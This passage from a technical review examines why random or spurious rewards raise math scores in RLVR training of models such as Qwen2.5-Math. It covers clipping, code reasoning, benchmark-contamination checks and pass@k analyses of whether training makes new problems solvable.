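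Each update still changes the model, so its score may fluctuate, but there is no obvious reason for it to go up. Shao and colleagues nevertheless saw gains of 15 to 20 points when they set the chance of a reward to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. At 0.001, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing a reward. They used 64 groups per step, so on average about one group per step affected the model.

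Their explanation is clipping. They split each batch of 1,024 responses into eight updates, so r, the ratio between a token's new and old probability, starts at 1 and drifts as the updates continue. Once r leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, clipping switches off whichever push, upward or downward, would take it further. With random rewards, this has three consequences:

- While r is between 0.8 and 1.2, both pushes are active and cancel out on average.
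- Above 1.2, only the downward push remains, so the probability tends to fall back.
- Below 0.8, only the upward push remains, so the probability tends to recover.

The DAPO team had noticed that the upper limit restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens but not of very likely ones. A very likely token can still get the upward push if its probability falls too far, for example from 0.85 to below 0.68. Over hundreds of updates, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do.

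In support of this, Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a bandit problem, a much simpler setting in which a program repeatedly picks one of a few options and receives a payoff. GRPO favored options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping, did not.

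Clipping provides no information about which answers are correct. If this explanation is right, random rewards help only if the model's existing habits are good and it doesn't yet use them consistently.

### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 even though it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a short program, predicted the program's output as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and suspect that the model's pre-training data contained many such solutions.

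Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with the weak and spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more, within 15 steps in most runs. It rose more slowly with the random reward but eventually reached 95.6%.

This is only a correlation, and the model may write code mainly on problems that suit code. To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues made untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

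| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | MATH-500 when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 → 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 → 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 → 18.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8 | 36.8 → 15.2 |

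Adding the sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered the scores of every model in the table outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. The 40.0 for OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, is based on only ten answers. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for including the word "python" increased its code use to above 99% within 20 training steps and raised its score at least as much as the prompt did.

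The increased use of code explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tracked individual problems and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from problems where it switched from ordinary language to code, and 21% came from problems where it used ordinary language both before and after training.

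When only responses without Python could earn rewards, the answer-box reward stopped working. The wrong-answer reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before but helped less on the AMC and AIME, while the correct-answer reward continued to help. A reward for avoiding repetition, given to any response in which no string appeared more than ten times, improved both Qwen2.5-Math models and did little or nothing for the others.

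Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and 94% of its gain came from problems where it stopped using code.

### The dispute over clipping

If clipping causes the gains from random rewards, disabling it should eliminate them. Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways. They deleted it from the program in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for a single update, which keeps r at 1. On average over several seeds, none of these runs improved meaningfully, while runs with clipping consistently did.

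However, some runs with clipping removed from the code still reached high scores. The runs with changed batch sizes were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had too little training to improve. The original June 2025 paper presents clipping as a conjecture and leaves the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 version names clipping as the explanation.

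In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They used the same model, training problems and main settings, but different training software and a different prompt. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

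The comparison of sizes is less decisive than it seems because, with random rewards, the large part has no consistent direction and mostly cancels out over many responses, while a small push that always points the same way would add up. The runs are stronger evidence. Both teams saw models improve without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for the effect, although it may make the effect more reliable. This is consistent with Oertell and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, in which PPO and GRPO could raise or lower scores considerably, while scores stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms without this kind of clipping.

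Chen and colleagues found that random rewards can raise scores without making the model more certain. Several other teams had reported that lowering entropy, which makes a model more certain, improves reasoning. Clipping lowered entropy in Chen and colleagues' runs, but without clipping, entropy rose and the scores often rose as well. Their theory predicts that random updates can move entropy either way. For a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has a probability below about 0.82, and rises if the probability is higher.

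Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of 16 answers are correct, correct rewards would give those answers a combined reward, measured from the group's mean, of n(16 − n)/16. Random rewards reduce this to zero on average. The loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when two are correct, so this formula doesn't favor strong models over very weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that for a strong model, more of the loss comes from withholding rewards from correct answers than from rewarding wrong ones. That could explain why a strong model trains more steadily, but not why it would improve.

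Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, it rose from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. A Llama model can therefore improve with random rewards after the right fine-tuning. However, DeepSeek reported 89.1 for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues allowed only 8,192 during training, so much of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its answers sooner.

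The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on past AIME problems, its score fluctuated without much improvement, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the much larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in early training.

### The same rewards, different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026) tests whether a model's accuracy is enough to explain its response to random rewards. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5. The number of wrong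 answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so the difference must come from the models.

Mao and colleagues then followed OLMo-2 through its whole development, using program-generated arithmetic word problems that the model can't have memorized. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from a baseline of 2.5, and random rewards by only 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

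That last result is fragile because four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5, account for most of the average. Over the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues often report the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it is.

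Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5, although the model had seen no real problems during training. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23. The improvement evidently doesn't require practice at solving problems. It seems to come from a change in how the model responds to a request for a solution, and Mao and colleagues accept that this change could be as superficial as generating answers more reliably.

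### Olmo 3 and Qwen3

Ettinger and colleagues ran a random-reward control on the Olmo 3 base model, using training problems filtered to remove overlaps with the model's earlier training data. Correct rewards on the math problems improved AIME 2024 and 2025 scores quickly in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Random rewards did not improve scores on any benchmark, and some scores fell. This is one of the clearest controls because the base model, the problems and the earlier training data are all public.

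Ettinger and colleagues also read the result as evidence that they had kept test problems out of the training data, but it is weak evidence. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards produced large gains on newly generated problems at some late mid-training checkpoints of the same 7B model, so such gains don't require leaked questions. A model that has seen the test problems could also fail to improve under random rewards, as an unlucky run does, so searching the training data directly is a better check.

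Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that rewarding wrong answers raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, a newer Qwen model, but not those of Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. They attribute most of the effect to memorized test problems. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that these small gains came from the model setting out its solutions in a more standard way.

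In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a series of surprising claims about reinforcement learning on several models and subjects. Many held only where the model already had a high pass@k on the task. On other tasks, the unusual methods produced little learning, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. This fits most of the results on random rewards but does not establish the mechanism behind them. Gupta and Joshi consider that question open because the competing studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

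### Comparing a correct-reward run with its control

Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so correct answers accounted for 7.7 points of the gain. The untrained model without a chat template is a better baseline and gives a similar figure. It scores 72.2, which is 6.3 points below the 78.5 reached with correct rewards and above the 70.8 reached with random ones. On this evidence, the random-reward run recovered performance that a different prompt would have produced without training. Shao and colleagues also got 68.8 from the untrained model by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

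But random and correct rewards changed the model differently, so the subtraction doesn't show that a correct-reward run is the random-reward effect plus a little extra. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code on 325 of the 500 problems. After 150 steps, it used code on 410 with random rewards and on 237 with correct ones. With correct rewards, code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that it was learning something real. The score gap between the two runs may also be larger on tests where the model has more to learn, as it was on AIME 2025.

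A control mainly changes what counts as evidence for a new method. If a new reward adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, that is very weak evidence for the reward, because random rewards produce the same gain. A gain of 15 points on OLMo2-7B would be much stronger evidence. However, if random rewards fail to raise the score of one model, that doesn't show they would fail on another model, or even on another checkpoint of the same model.

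The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely run such controls and test several model families. Researchers also need several seeds, since the score in a single random-reward run can rise or fall by chance. Each run in the original study took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

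## Checking whether the benchmark was in the training data

A control run can show whether correct rewards helped, but not whether the benchmark was in the training data. Benchmark problems and their solutions are widely available on the web, and a model that has memorized an answer can produce it without solving the problem. The obvious check is to search the training data, but outsiders can't do that for Llama or Qwen, so they look for signs of memorization in the models' outputs.

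### Completing unfinished problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues cut test problems short and had models continue the text without a chat template, always choosing the most likely next token. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

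The table shows the percentage of problems that each base model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text.

| Base model | MATH-500 | AMC (83 problems) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 33.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
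| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dates are the most persuasive evidence that the benchmark was in the training data. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, after AIME 2024 and before AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. No model completed any of the LiveMathBench problems, which are from a May 2025 version. If Qwen were just good at predicting how math problems end, it should have completed a few of the newer ones.

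The cut-off point also matters. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems, which it can't have read, and Llama completed 10%. AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", so the last fifth can be easy to guess. The 60% results are much harder to explain by guessing.

Tu and colleagues repeated the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to check whether Qwen was better at completing text in general. When shown 80% of each question, Llama completed 19.9% of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5% and Qwen2.5-32B 23.1%. Qwen therefore has no consistent advantage outside math. Math problems may follow more predictable patterns than factual questions, but that would have helped Qwen on LiveMathBench too.

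A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail to complete problems it was trained on. The post-trained version of Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 43.6% for its base model. Both were pretrained on the same text, but post-training changed how the model continues an unfinished question. The test also misses problems that appeared in the training data in translation or in different words. Tu and colleagues describe the test as precise but not exhaustive, which seems right.

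### Recognizing a problem and remembering its answer

A model that can complete a question has probably read it, but may not remember the answer, so Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct final answer. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Share of the problem shown | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
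| 100% | 68.5 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 57.3 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 45.5 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 31.0 | 14.2 | 0 | 3.1 |

On AIME 2024, the model scored 14.2 when shown less than half of each question and 18.3 when shown all of it. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses can't explain the 14.2. On AIME 2025, hiding most of each question reduced the score to zero, as expected if the model had not seen the questions in training.

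The model could still have recited the question from memory and then solved it, and many of its continuations contain coherent reasoning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and without random sampling, it completed 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly. With the full questions, it answers 72.2% correctly. If it solved the recited questions at that rate, it would get about 39% right (0.546 × 0.722), so the 53.6% is some evidence that it remembered answers. But the questions it can recite may be easier than average, and it may also have solved some that it recited with small changes in wording.

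Memorization alone can't explain a gain from reinforcement learning, because the model was trained on the problems before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning would have to make the answers easier to recall. Wu and colleagues propose that random rewards first train the model to use the answer format and then, through clipping, raise the probability of tokens that were already likely. In a memorized problem, those tokens include the answer.

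One piece of evidence for memorization is the similarity between a model's responses before and after training. It was measured with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on newly generated arithmetic. This difference is consistent with memorization but doesn't establish it, because a model that knows how to solve a familiar kind of problem may also write similar solutions each time, while long calculations full of decimals leave more room for differences.

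### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the gains from random rewards. Either Qwen had memorized the test problems, or it was so good at math that even noisy training helped. They reasoned that if its math ability were responsible, random rewards should also work on problems no model had seen.

They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and called the resulting set RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then combines these with the four basic operations. There are 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

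45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its reference answer is 8586.00036544592. A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the reference answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8585 earns about 0.5, and 4293, half the right value, earns 0.25.

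The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. They plotted average reward instead of accuracy, so the results can't be compared directly with a MATH-500 score.

- With correct rewards, the test reward rose steadily. It ended above the level the untrained model reached when the best of its 16 attempts at each problem counted.
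- With random rewards, training was unstable. Small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format, faded on ten-step problems.
- With inverted rewards, which are high for bad answers and low for good ones, performance quickly collapsed.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed a similar pattern, but even correct rewards did not take it past its own best-of-16 level.

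This is good evidence that correct rewards can improve a model on problems it has never seen, but much weaker evidence that memorization caused the MATH-500 gains, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A competition problem requires finding a method, and the arithmetic is usually simple. RandomCalculation supplies the method and tests whether the model can carry it out precisely. Qwen gets worse at this as the number of steps grows, so its existing habits may not be good enough for random rewards to bring out. If so, random rewards would fail on ten-step problems whether the MATH-500 gains came from memorization or from those habits.

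A better test would use new competition problems but keep the training set and rewards from the MATH-500 runs. *Spurious Rewards* comes close to this with AIME 2025, where the random reward helped little. But Mao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes helped OLMo-2 on newly generated problems.

### Replies to the memorization account

*Mirage or Method?*, by a separate group whose first author is also named Wu, argues in direct reply that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. The group used Operation, a part of the KOR-Bench reasoning test in which each problem defines a new mathematical symbol and asks for a calculation with it. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could exactly complete the text of any Operation problem, even when shown 80% of it.

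| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct answer | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Random | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Wrong answer | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Answer format only | 37.2 | 68.8 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points, nearly doubling it, and memorization is unlikely to explain the gain. Learning the format could account for about 10 of those points. Llama's gain is less impressive, since rewarding the format alone worked almost as well as random rewards.

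The group expected the same result on Counterfactual, another part of KOR-Bench where they found no contamination and both models were already capable. Random rewards did raise Qwen's score from 17.2 to 30.8, but rewarding wrong answers lowered it to 12.8, and Llama's score of 86.4 hardly changed with either. Being good at a task therefore doesn't reliably predict a gain. Still, the Operation result is hard to reconcile with the claim that spurious rewards only help models retrieve memorized answers.

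Chen and colleagues also reject memorization as the main cause. They point to the Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which improved on MATH-500 with random rewards. But they state that its base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain can't rule out memorization. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same test problems as the 7B model, did not improve in the same way. This result is more useful because it suggests that exposure to the test problems is not enough to produce the gain, although the smaller model may have memorized less.

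### Looking for memorized answers inside Qwen

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues reported on what changes inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trains on spurious rewards. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, it rose for both. The researchers conclude that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

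A question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Copying internal signals between the two versions of the model traced the shortcut mainly to layers 18 to 20. Restoring part of those layers to its state before training lowered accuracy on the leaked questions from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva Math. Accuracy on the other questions barely changed.

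The experiment's weakness is that it counts any question the model learned to answer as leaked. The leaked MATH-500 group was supposed to contain only questions the untrained model had got wrong, but that model scored 78% on them, so it could evidently answer many of them already. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the problems when given the first 60% of the text, hardly more than Llama, yet restoring the layers hurt performance more there than on MATH-500. Those layers may do something other than retrieve leaked answers.

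A more selective experiment gives a rough idea of how much the shortcut matters. Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognize prompts that seemed to trigger it. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer. When the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for the flagged questions, the model got 19 questions wrong again. The other 109 of the 128 answers (85%) stayed correct. This probably underestimates the shortcut's role, because the team found that it also depends partly on other layers.

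The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the researchers left the neurons unchanged on those benchmarks and the scores stayed the same. This is evidence that the detector is selective, but it can't show whether the same change to the neurons would have harmed performance on new problems.

### New exams

A test that didn't exist during training avoids most of these difficulties. Runwal and colleagues used AIME 2026, which appeared after all their PRISM training runs had finished. Two models that had already been through mid-training improved on it over the course of reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3-8B from about 33% to 37% and Mistral-Small-24B from about 30% to 38%.

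If they used 64 attempts per problem, as they did for the earlier exams, random sampling gives each gain a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, so both gains are probably real for this exam. Granite's gain is small, though, about one more problem out of 30, and it could easily be different on another year's exam.

Before reinforcement learning but after mid-training, Granite scored 37.2 on AIME 2024 and 28.0 on AIME 2025. Its score of about 33 on the 2026 exam falls between the two. Mistral-Small's score of 30 also falls between its earlier scores of 32.9 and 27.3. Exams vary in difficulty, but a model that depended heavily on leaked problems should have scored lower on the new exam than on either earlier one, and neither model did.

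AIME 2025 is a clean test for Qwen2.5, which was released before the exam, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on its problems. The exam also has to be newer than the reinforcement learning problems and any solutions from stronger models used in training, since either could contain test questions. A base model's release date therefore doesn't show whether a later version was trained on the exam.

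### Altered problems and searchable data

Another remedy is to change a known problem so that the memorized answer is wrong. The number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, so seven values of n above 1 work, and Qwen answered 7. If 2³⁶ replaces 2²⁴, the answer becomes 8, and a model that repeats 7 instead of counting the divisors will fail. A large drop in score from the original problems to the altered ones suggests recall.

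Changing the numbers can make a problem harder, so a drop in accuracy isn't always due to memorization. A model may also have memorized the method and applied it correctly to the new numbers, which most people would accept as solving the problem. Programs such as the one behind RandomCalculation can generate unlimited new questions, but usually of a narrow kind.

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in a test problem. OLMo's training data can be searched this way. The search can find exact copies reliably but may miss translations and rewordings. Yan and colleagues instead gave partial prompts to OLMo-2 7B and found no sign of memorization.

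Researchers could also use OLMo to measure how often the partial-prompt test misses a leaked problem, which nobody can determine for Qwen. They could choose problems that they know are in OLMo's training text and count how many the model fails to complete.

Tu and colleagues recommend combining partial prompts of several lengths with at least one clean test and, where the data is available, text matching, though they did no text matching themselves. Wu and colleagues, whose contamination study appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, also recommend testing several model families where possible.

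### Gains on problems the models had not seen

RLVR still improves scores on new problems, but the gains vary widely. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero gained almost nothing on AIME 2025, while Open-Reasoner-Zero gained 15.7 points. The two PRISM models' gains on AIME 2026 fall in between. The largest gains are on generated problems that resemble the training set, such as the word problems on which Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2.

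Most of the AIME gains are smaller than those on MATH-500. Leaked MATH-500 problems could be one reason, but AIME problems are also much harder. Estimating the effect of leakage fairly would require new problems as easy as those in MATH-500.

Leakage is less of a concern for Llama's MATH-500 gains, since Llama could complete only 3.8% of the problems in Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test. These gains are modest but probably more trustworthy than Qwen's. Llama's largest gains from zero RL were on GSM8K, which the test did not include.

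## Testing whether more problems become solvable

A model's score on new problems can rise because it solves problems it could not solve before or because it needs fewer attempts on problems it could already solve. Pass@1 can't separate the two, because a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to that model's score. Researchers therefore compare models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, with k much larger than 1.

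Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. A base model solves eight of them with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other two. After training, the model solves six with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other four. The base model's pass@k is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^k), and the trained model's is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k).

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
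| 2 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The trained model is more than three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at k = 7 and ends up solving two more problems. The curves don't show which problems each model solves, so they would look the same even if one of the trained model's six were a problem the base model never solves. A lead for the base model at large k therefore doesn't prove that training made no new problems solvable. Checking this requires comparing the two models' results on each problem.

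### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew such curves for five base models. They mostly used trained versions that others had released. Zeng and colleagues supplied the trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B. The other two trained models were Oat-Zero, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DAPO's 32B model. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained version, with no worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME 2024. On OlympiadBench it was 128 for Qwen and 1,024 for Llama.

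The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began with leads of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models still overtook them. DeepSeek's researchers had reported a similar pattern in 2024, but only for one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks.

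Comparing models by pass@k at large k is less sensitive to formatting than comparing them by pass@1, although formatting still has some effect. A base model that rarely puts its answer in the required box gets a poor pass@1, but at k = 128 a few of its answers will probably be in the right form.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on another 821.

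| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose by 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Meanwhile, pass@1 on the training problems continued to rise, from 26.1 to 42.5.

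Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large k, but their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms doesn't support so strong a claim. On MATH-500, all six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256, and three of the six did so on the Omni-MATH test. The differences are small, so it seems that a short run leaves coverage about the same and a long run on the same problems reduces it.

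### Evidence that the solutions were already there

The team then compared which problems each model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The version trained by Zeng and colleagues solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the untrained model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

RLVR lowers entropy, so less varied answers could explain the lost problems. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 also helped but did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much worse.

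Their next test used perplexity. For a response of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ) )

where P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the question and the earlier tokens. The researchers took two AIME 2024 problems and had the base model and the trained model write 16 responses to each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. The trained model was therefore writing text that the base model already considered likely.

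Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide one crucial step. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is 1.11. If one token, where the solution depends on an unusual idea, instead has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to 1.12, even though the base model would take that step about once in 10,000 tries.

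The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. Oat-Zero started from the same base model but did not achieve this. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. But the distilled model had the advantage of a teacher about a hundred times its size, while Oat-Zero had only its own attempts to learn from.

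Yue and colleagues suggest a reason for the limit. Programs that learn Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning can start from nothing and keep finding new strategies. A language model has vastly more possible outputs, so it can find correct answers only because pre-training has already made sensible text likely. But pre-training also limits how far the model can change, because most responses unlike those it usually produces are nonsense and get no reward. Training therefore favors the kinds of responses it already produced.

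### Mistral-Small-24B and longer training

Zeng and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their own pass@k curves a month earlier. Their trained Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model at every k up to 128, averaged over AIME 2024 and AMC23. During training, its pass@1 rose above the base model's pass@8, and the gap between its own pass@1 and pass@8 widened. If training had only made the model more consistent, that gap should have narrowed.

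Yue and colleagues tested the Qwen and Llama models from that project but not this one, so nobody has shown where its curves would cross, if they do. They used the same two benchmarks but allowed up to 1,024 attempts, eight times as many. The base model also struggles to present its answers, as its MMLU scores show, and this may affect the results. If only one in ten of its math responses ended in a readable answer, 128 attempts would yield only about 13 readable answers. The curves would then cross later, but that would tell us little about the model's reasoning. Still, a lead of at least 13 points at every k is hard to attribute to sampling luck.

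*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. In the Omni-MATH runs, more steps reduced what the model could solve, so the effect evidently depends on more than the number of steps. A long run on 2,000 problems mostly repeats problems the model has already learned, which a long run on a wide supply of new ones can avoid.

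### Overtraining on problems already solved

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offered an explanation for the loss at large k. (This is not the team that studied clipping with random rewards.) If a model solves a problem with probability p, the problem contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k, and a small increase in p raises that contribution at a rate of

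k (1 − p)^(k−1)

When k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is 256 at p = 0 but less than a trillionth at p = 1/8, the estimate from one correct answer in a group of eight. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256. It can still do harm, because each update makes the model's most likely solutions even more likely at the expense of others. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

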